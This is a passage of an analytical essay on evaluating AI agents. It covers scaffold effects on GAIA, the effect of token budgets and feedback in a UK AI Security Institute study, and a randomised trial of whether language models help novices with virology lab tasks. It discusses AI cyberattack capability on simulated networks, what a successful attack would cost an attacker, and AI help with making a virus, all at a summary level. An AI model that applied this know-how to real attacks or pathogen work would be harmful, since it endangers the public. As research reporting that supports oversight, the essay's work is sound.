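Published scores for one model under two scaffolds rarely show what the scaffold alone contributed, because teams that change it usually change the prompts or the budget as well. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gave an early example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for AI systems to fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the paper's own simple scaffold, which had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. However, the best scaffolds of the time also tended to use more computation and prompts written for the benchmark, so the structure of the scaffold can't explain all 29 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a similarly large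 gap for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 68% and 34% under two public scaffolds.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) set out to change only the scaffold, and published the predictions and planned analyses before collecting data. GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One question asks for the last word before the second chorus of the fifth single from Michael Jackson's sixth studio album. A system has to identify the album and the single, find the lyrics, and locate the right line. A program then checks the short answer.

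Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest of GAIA's three levels, and 86 from Level 2. Five models tried each of the 139 questions three times under each of three scaffolds, for a total of 6,255 attempts. Three of the models were from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from weakest to strongest), and the other two were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

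### Three ways to run the same model

The baseline scaffold, ReAct, is a single loop in which the model reasons about the task, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it has an answer.

The planner-actor-rater scaffold divides the work into three roles. The planner writes a short plan without using tools. The actor follows the plan with tools and submits an answer. The rater decides whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If not, it gives a reason, and the planner revises the plan.

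In planner-then-executor, the model writes one detailed plan without using tools, then receives that plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. The planner never sees what the executor finds, so it can't correct a plan that rests on a wrong guess.

### How far the scores moved

The scaffold gap is a model's accuracy under its best scaffold minus its accuracy under its worst. The table shows this gap in percentage points, first for all attempts and then without the attempts that a software fault cut short.

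| Model | Level 1, all attempts | Level 1, fault removed | Level 2, all attempts | Level 2, fault removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The smallest gaps may be due to chance. A gap can't be negative, so even three equally good scaffolds would usually show one. Judging by the uncertainty in Starace's pairwise comparisons, chance alone would give GPT-5.5 a gap of about 4 points at Level 2, where the observed gap was 6.

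The fault began partway through the study, when Anthropic's service started returning an error code that its own programming library didn't recognise. It ended 314 of Starace's attempts without an answer, all with Claude models under the two planning scaffolds, which used a different tool from ReAct's to reach web pages.

With planner-actor-rater, Opus got 180 of its 258 Level 2 attempts right and lost 43 to the fault. Its accuracy is 70% if the lost attempts count as wrong and 84% if they are excluded. With ReAct, Opus lost no attempts to the fault and scored 56%, so the gap between the scaffolds is 14 or 28 percentage points.

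The lower figure, 14 points, assumes that Opus would have failed all 43 lost attempts, and the higher one, 28 points, assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest. If it had succeeded half that often on the lost attempts, the gap would be 21 points. These attempts involved fetching web pages, so they may have been harder than average. Readers need both figures because the higher one leaves out a sixth of the attempts and the lower one treats a software fault as a weakness of the scaffold. Counting every attempt isn't always the more cautious choice, since at Level 1 it raises Opus's gap from 3 points to 13.

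Only five of the lost attempts were first tries, and none of those were Opus's. Comparing first tries alone would therefore be a cleaner check, though it would use only a third of the data.

### What happened to the four predictions

Starace predicted that at least one model's Level 1 accuracy would differ by 10 points or more between scaffolds. Haiku's did, at 23% with planner-then-executor and 46% with each of the other scaffolds.

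Another prediction was that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. With every attempt counted, it had a clear advantage at Level 2 for Haiku (11 points) and Opus (14 points). Removing the faulty attempts made the advantage clear for Sonnet too, at both levels. The Level 2 advantages for Gemini (6 points) and GPT-5.5 (2 points) could be due to chance.

Starace also expected planner-then-executor to help most on questions that came with documents. This held for only one of the ten combinations of model and level, and no longer held for that one after Starace removed the faulty attempts. But the test was weak, because only 16 questions had documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct, so planning couldn't have improved their scores there.

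The most important prediction was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, so elicitation gaps would shrink as models improved. With faulty attempts removed, the Level 1 gaps fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, they were 26, 22 and 28, so Opus, the strongest Claude model, depended on the scaffold most. With every attempt counted, Sonnet had the smallest gap of the three at both levels. Starace rejected the prediction and suggested two possible explanations. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability on hard tasks, or Opus may have had little room to vary at Level 1, where it scored above 80% with every scaffold after faulty attempts were removed.

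*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds and found equally mixed results. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but there was almost no relationship on another (+0.16).

### The baseline had different tools

The scaffolds didn't all have the same tools. ReAct ran as it comes with the evaluation software, with a web browser and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor instead of the browser. Comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, as Starace acknowledges. Comparing the two planning scaffolds avoids this problem because their tools were the same.

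The table gives accuracy at Level 2, in per cent. Where there are two figures, the second leaves out the faulty attempts.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 / 50.7 | 22.5 / 24.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 / 74.4 | 59.7 / 71.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 / 83.7 | 65.5 / 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

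Opus's large gap is between ReAct and the other two scaffolds. Those two have the same tools, and their scores differ by 4 points, or by 1 without the faulty attempts. Either difference could be due to chance. Much of the 28-point gap may therefore come from the search tool.

This also weakens the case against the prediction about stronger models. With the tools held constant, the Level 2 differences for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are 20, 2 and 4 points, or 26, 3 and 1 without the faulty attempts. Those figures roughly fit the prediction, but Gemini's difference of 11 points doesn't, since it is one of the strongest models. So strong models can depend heavily on their set-up, but the study doesn't show that they depend on the structure of the scaffold more than weak ones do.

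The same two columns give the clearest example of an interaction, meaning that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Switching from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor raised Gemini's accuracy by 11 points and lowered Haiku's by 20. The average effect, a drop of about 5 points, would be a bad prediction for either model. Starace tested for interactions by fitting two statistical models to all the results. One assumed that a change of scaffold shifts the log-odds of success equally for every AI model, and the other allowed a different shift for each. The second fitted much better (p < 0.0001), with or without the faulty attempts.

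Some of the interaction may also come from the tools. The search tool used each provider's own search service where one existed, so Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 may have used different services. That could help explain why only the Claude models clearly gained from planner-actor-rater.

Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, a departure from the registered plan, because its cost was hard to predict in pilot runs. A model using extended reasoning may plan without being prompted to, so the planning scaffolds might add less in normal use. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, all with Claude models. The answers to these GAIA questions are also public, so a model may have memorised some of them.

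ReAct was slower and less efficient, averaging 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. Starace reports that the planning scaffolds also recovered more often from tool errors, but the evidence is weak. Planner-actor-rater's average recovery rate of 57% includes a 100% rate for Haiku based on a single attempt, and GPT-5.5 and Opus recovered about as often with ReAct as with planner-actor-rater.

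### Rankings of systems and rankings of models

Even if scores change, the order of the models might stay the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to support this with data on 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks. The study used a selection of each benchmark's tasks to predict results on the full benchmark. When the test agents used a scaffold that had played no part in choosing the tasks, the predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90%. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell only from 0.95 to 0.92, and about 90% of pairs were in the right order.

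But each agent in these rankings is a model together with its scaffold. Ndzomga's result means that a cheaper test can rank complete systems in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. It doesn't show that models keep their order when their scaffolds change.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated both kinds of stability for nine benchmarks, including GAIA. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of rankings of fixed systems was between 0.94 and 0.99. For rankings of the underlying models, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. They calculate the reliability of a model ranking as follows:

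reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks better, S is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and E is the remaining variance. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and the last term but leaves S/s unchanged. For example, if S is as large as M, the reliability of a test with one scaffold can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks it has. With four scaffolds, the limit is 0.8. On the nine real benchmarks, an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. The individual estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

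In Starace's Level 2 results, the top-ranked model depends on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 comes first with ReAct, and Gemini comes first with planner-then-executor. With planner-actor-rater, GPT-5.5 comes first if every attempt is counted, and Opus does if faulty attempts are excluded. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness, another word for scaffold, can reverse the order of models on a benchmark. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models varied across the three benchmarks, but Kimi did best with the same harness on all of them.

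Some evidence, however, suggests that the choice of model matters more on average than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. But the analysis gave each harness a single average effect, so a harness that helped some models and hurt others could appear to make no difference.

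A scaffold can also hide the differences between models by doing the task for them. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which a system collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. Zhang and colleagues then left those decisions to the models and marked the submissions against the true records. Eight models now scored from 0 to 0.97 out of 1. Neither change was enough by itself, because the original scorer gave invented records the same mark as correct ones.

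### Small effects on safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects across 60,112 responses. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, either directly or through one of three scaffolds. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests. ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and so did a scaffold in which a critic reviewed each answer. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts and combines the results, lowered it by 7.3 points.

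Much of the map-reduce effect occurred because the scaffold usually left out the multiple-choice options when it passed on the parts of a question, so the model had to work on open-ended questions instead. When Gringras put the options back in a test on bias and truthfulness, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, while Llama 4 recovered none.

Answer format had a large effect even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, scores on the three safety benchmarks were about 5 to 20 points higher when the questions were open-ended rather than multiple-choice, though the two formats were also scored differently. With the format fixed, a scaffold that showed the whole question to several workers made almost no difference. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with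 it and 843 without it.

These results are compatible with Starace's. A model can answer most of the safety questions in one step, and only about a quarter of the ReAct responses included a tool call. GAIA questions usually require tools, so the scaffold has much more influence on whether a model succeeds.

The averages also obscure large differences between models and between types of question. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The scaffold with a critic had little effect overall, but it cut accuracy from 85% to 68% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer. A small average effect therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model will behave the same way in a new scaffold.

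### Claims that survive a change of scaffold

Large differences between models can persist when the scaffold changes. At Level 2 in Starace's study, Haiku came last and Sonnet second to last under all three scaffolds, whether or not the faulty attempts are counted. The order of the other three models changed with the scaffold. Claims about a model and its scaffold as a complete system are also fairly safe, as long as nobody applies them to the same model in a different scaffold.

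Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. This is a problem for capability thresholds, which depend on whether a model reaches a given level, not on how it ranks. A score below the threshold with one scaffold is weak evidence that the model would stay below it with another. Developers should therefore test several scaffolds and report each result.

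## Changing the computing budget: the UK AI Security Institute's study

Most tests limit how many tokens a model can use, so a model may fail only because it ran out. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied how much this matters by raising the limit while keeping the scaffold fixed. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted five benchmarks in a simple ReAct loop. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), added earlier results from two of its cybersecurity tests. This brought the total to twelve models and seven benchmarks, although only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took all seven.

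Each attempt was limited to 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, 50 million on a set of self-contained security tasks, and 100 million on a simulated company network. McFadyen and colleagues describe these limits as ten to a thousand times the usual defaults, though some published software evaluations already allowed more than half as much.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so whenever the running text of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one it received a prompt to refine the answer or try something quite different. If three or more answers in a row meant the same thing, a separate language model ended the attempt.

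On the five main benchmarks, every model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback and five without. With feedback, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. Without feedback, it saw only the message "Your answer has been saved".

### Reading a cumulative success curve

A cumulative success curve shows, for every number of tokens, the share of attempts that had succeeded by then. For attempt i, let s be its best score and κ the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. Then

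S_i(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the average of S_i(t) over all attempts. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task with a limit of 10 million tokens. It succeeds after 0.4 million, 2 million and 6 million tokens, and fails twice. The curve stands at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. A test with a limit of 1 million would have reported 20%.

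The curve's results for small token budgets come from the same long attempts, measured partway through. A model that knew it had only a million tokens might have worked faster and done better than the curve shows.

If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues say that a curve has reached a plateau if its slope at the limit is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They calculate the slope from the last doubling of the budget, so a gain of about 0.3 points in that doubling counts as still rising. On a small benchmark, a single success can exceed this threshold. The study used only 12 tasks from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Each model made 60 attempts in each feedback condition, so one success in the last doubling raises the curve by 1.7 points.

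A plateau is also weaker evidence of a capability limit than it appears to be. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on four of the five main benchmarks ended with tokens left over because the model kept giving the same answer. The flat part of those curves therefore comes largely from attempts that had already stopped. A scaffold that made the model check its work or start again might have put the remaining tokens to use, but the study tried only one scaffold.

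### Gains on the five main benchmarks

The table shows how much the average score rose between the highest usual budget and the study's limit. The gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
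| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs and extensions) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath gain is about one and a half problems out of twelve, and it varied greatly between models. The problems are also public, so the newer models' training data may have included some of them.

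The gains on the two software benchmarks are small mostly because of the budget at which the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the study for a wider audience, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The "usual" budgets are also rough estimates. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources, and 42 gave no token limit. For the software benchmarks, the researchers had to use their own runs to convert limits on time or turns into tokens.

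On HealthBench, by contrast, scores barely improved when the budget was hundreds of times larger than the usual one of only 16,000 tokens. All six models reached a plateau within the usual budget. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, the scaffold may not have suited the task, or the marking may have been too noisy to show an improvement.

On TerminalBench, all six curves were still rising at the limit, as were all ten on the security tasks, where the limit was 50 million tokens. An earlier AISI post, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that models solved about 8% of such tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If a doubling adds 5 percentage points, then gaining another 20 points takes 16 times as many tokens.

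Returns can still run out. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research non-profit MIRI, finds a plateau in every release period it covers, although the largest useful budget grows over time. The two studies' results are consistent if the budget limits in McFadyen and colleagues' study were too low to reach the newer models' plateaus. There is some sign of this on FrontierMath, where the curves of the two oldest models flattened early while those of later models generally kept rising.

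### What newer models did with large budgets

A newer model can outscore an older one at a large budget because it solves tasks the older one can't (reach), solves the same tasks more consistently (reliability), or needs fewer tokens to solve them (efficiency). McFadyen and colleagues measured all three on every benchmark except the simulated network, which is a single task. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts, so that one lucky success wasn't enough.

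Reach grew on all six benchmarks. The fitted difference between the oldest and newest models was 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the security tasks, but less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, and efficiency improved on four of the six. On the 27 security tasks that all ten models could solve, the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest, according to the fitted trend. However, AISI says newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

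Small budgets can therefore hide the difference between two generations of models and make progress look slower. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours on its security tasks. With 50 million tokens, the estimate is about 14 hours, and the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper. The 14-hour estimate is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours.

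Budgets affect time horizons because longer tasks use more tokens. In AISI's data and METR's, doubling the time a task takes a person multiplies the tokens an AI system needs by between 1.6 and 2, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to treating the longer time horizon from a larger budget as a gain from extra thinking. When a two-hour job takes twice as many tokens as a one-hour job, the cost stays at the same fraction of what a person would charge, and the extra tokens go toward more work. I think the objection is right, and it matters for anyone who wants to know whether AI progress depends on ever larger spending, but a tester has to provide the tokens either way.

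The link between a task's length and the tokens needed to solve it isn't fixed, either. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the security tasks that take experts eight hours or more. It did so in every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could not have raised its success rate on those tasks.

### Being told whether an answer is right

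Allowing repeated answers raised success on all five main benchmarks, but the effect of feedback varied. On Humanity's Last Exam, answers after the first added 25.2 percentage points when the models received feedback on whether their answers were right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, later answers added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

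The likely reason is that the models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench or FrontierMath, a model can run a program and see what happens, so it learns less from being told whether its answer is correct. A model answering an expert question from memory has nothing to check its answer against. Being told "incorrect" gives it a reason to abandon an answer it would otherwise have repeated, even though it doesn't learn the right one. McFadyen and colleagues left out the exam's multiple-choice questions because a model with feedback could have tried each option until it found the right one.

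Feedback is a condition, like a tool or a token limit, and many users can't supply it. A programmer often can by running tests, but someone who asks about a rare disease usually can't. The cybersecurity runs all gave the model feedback on success. This is fairly realistic, since an attacker can normally see whether an attempt has worked, but the results don't measure how the models would do without feedback.

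Even the figures without feedback overstate how well the models perform, because an attempt earned full credit if any of its answers was right, whereas a real user would have to pick out the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first answer or only the last, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct repair kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

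### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among ten attempts of 1 million each. AISI calls these serial and parallel uses of compute. A long attempt gives the model room to explore and correct mistakes, while starting over can free it from a bad early decision.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten at the same total budget. The table gives the average success rate at each benchmark's limit, and the total budget at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

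| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten do better from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

One long attempt was therefore the better choice on the last three benchmarks until the budget was close to the limit. An attempt on these benchmarks needs many steps to succeed, and a tenth of a modest budget isn't enough. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems, however, so a single problem could change it.

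The column for ten attempts counts a task as solved if any of the ten was right, which again assumes that someone can identify the right answer. It also counts a task as solved if a wrong answer is mistakenly marked right on any of the ten attempts. Such errors hardly matter on Humanity's Last Exam, because the language model that marked the answers accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong ones in a check.

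The 28-point gain on HealthBench is more doubtful, and some of it is probably noise. An attempt counted as a success if it scored at least 0.38, the median. In a similar check, the marker scored 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high. McFadyen and colleagues reply that it was too harsh about as often, so the errors should cancel. They would cancel in an average, but not when a single score at or above the threshold is enough for success.

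### The Last Ones

AISI built The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a long operation, not just isolated tasks. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody is actively defending. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

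AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), one was an early internal version and the other was the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. The figures below for Opus 4.6 and the early checkpoint come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and those for the April checkpoint come from its later post on the pace of progress.

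| Model | Runs completed on less than 30 million tokens | Runs completed by 100 million | Average steps by 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | at least 19 |

AISI doesn't state an average for the April checkpoint, but six of the ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the average must be above 19 even if the other four completed none.

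A test limited to 10 million tokens would have recorded no completed runs for any of the three, and an overseer might have concluded that none could finish the attack. At 100 million tokens, the completion rates are 0%, 30% and 60%. These rates are imprecise. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, and the difference between three and six completed runs could easily be chance. AISI's other range, an industrial network called Cooling Tower, provides better evidence that the April checkpoint was stronger, because the early checkpoint never completed it and the April one did in 3 of 10 runs.

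Three complete runs raised the early checkpoint's average, accounting for 96 of the roughly 220 steps across all ten runs. The checkpoint was much better at finishing than Opus 4.6, but its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not far beyond Opus 4.6's 16. The average number of steps is more useful for assessing attacks in which partial access would already do serious harm, and the completion rate is more useful for attacks that matter only if they succeed completely.

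The curves for Opus 4.6 and the early checkpoint were still rising at 100 million tokens, so both might have got further with more. McFadyen and colleagues, who used five runs per model, report a plateau for the April checkpoint, at a high level but short of all 32 steps. One extra step in any of the five runs would have raised its average by 0.6 points, twice what their definition allows, so no run can have made progress during the last 50 million tokens. Any run that hadn't already finished all 32 steps was stuck, but the curve doesn't show why. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI says of GLM-5.2, an open model, that a run may stall because the model lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. Better tools or notes might help with the second problem.

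Later models have surpassed these results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 complete nearly the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported success on a better-protected network.

### Who could pay for a capability

The horizontal axis of a success curve can also be expressed in money. METR (2026) treats a score as a function of expenditure, whether in dollars, hours or tokens. The low end of the curve then shows what a hobbyist or small criminal group could get from the model, and the high end shows what a company or government could get. Safeguards that rely on attackers being few and well funded therefore do not protect against a capability that appears at the low end.

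Runs with the largest computing budgets in this study were cheap. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on one of its ranges at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On the self-contained security tasks, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators spend much more in total because they need many tasks and many repeats to estimate a success rate, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

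If most runs fail, the cost of one run understates the cost of a success. Irregular, a security company that works with AISI, proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a run costs $85 and three in ten succeed, a success costs about $283. Stopping every run at a fifth of the budget would cut the cost of a run to about $17, but that money is wasted if no run succeeds that early. At very large budgets, the cost per success rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Evaluators can look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is roughly what a sensible attacker with limited money would choose.

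Someone with more money can go past that point or pay for repeated runs. At a 30% success rate, ten independent runs give a 97% chance of at least one success. Some projects have used far more tokens than The Last Ones allows. AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on an Epoch AI test that asks models to rebuild existing programs, and made progress that earlier models could not.

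The same capability also gets cheaper over time. On security tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. On The Last Ones, a full run with DeepSeek's model costs $1.19 but gets less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is not a cheap substitute there. A curve measured in tokens stays valid for the model it describes, but any dollar figures given with it should be dated because prices change.

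Besides tokens, an attacker would need a scaffold, security software and starting access to the network. AISI's staff supplied these, and the price of a run does not include them.

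## When the capability must pass through a person: two randomised trials

AISI's cyber tests have no user. The model runs its own commands, and a program checks whether the attack worked. When someone uses a model in a laboratory, or asks it about a bad headache, that person has to describe the situation, judge the reply and act on it. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it, and point out that inexperienced programmers might create malware with a model that can't create it alone. In other cases, a model does well alone but the people using it do badly.

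Human uplift studies compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. Uplift is the success rate of people with the model minus the success rate of people without it. The model's success rate alone minus the success rate of people using it is a kind of elicitation gap, in which ordinary users do the eliciting. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly alone, and people answer 50% correctly with it and 40% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points and the gap is 40.

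### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models helped beginners with practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together simulate how a scientist would make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

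All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were assigned to groups. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with unlimited attempts and no technical help from staff. The models were the latest from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors didn't know which group had produced the samples.

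The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The table shows this result and the two results for growing cells, the task where the models seemed to help most.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
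| Growing cells, people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant (P = 0.025), and it could still be due to chance. It was one of several secondary comparisons, and Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach.

Other measures also favoured the group with models. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the group with models completed the step. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, the organisation that ran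 the trial, calls this a positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

### What the trial could have missed

Nine people in total completed the core tasks, so the main comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with them could be anything from under 2% to about 17%.

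Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

The result is still informative about large effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift. A fivefold uplift is well outside the interval for these models and users.

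An overseer should also look at the absolute rates. Five people (6.6%) completed all three core tasks without any AI, and at that rate about 66 of a thousand similar people would succeed. But the trial left out much of what a real attempt would involve. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

### Wrong advice or inexperienced hands?

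Written tests had suggested that these models would help more. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by a co-author of the trial (METR, 2026). Before the results came out, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

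A common explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people get from laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, a task that experts had expected to be hard because of the tacit knowledge involved. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals not to rely too heavily on inexperience as a protection.

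The models' advice was also often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the group with models. They focused on the DNA task, where people had to choose components and a method before doing anything by hand. That choice is purely computational, so a language model could in principle have made it correctly.

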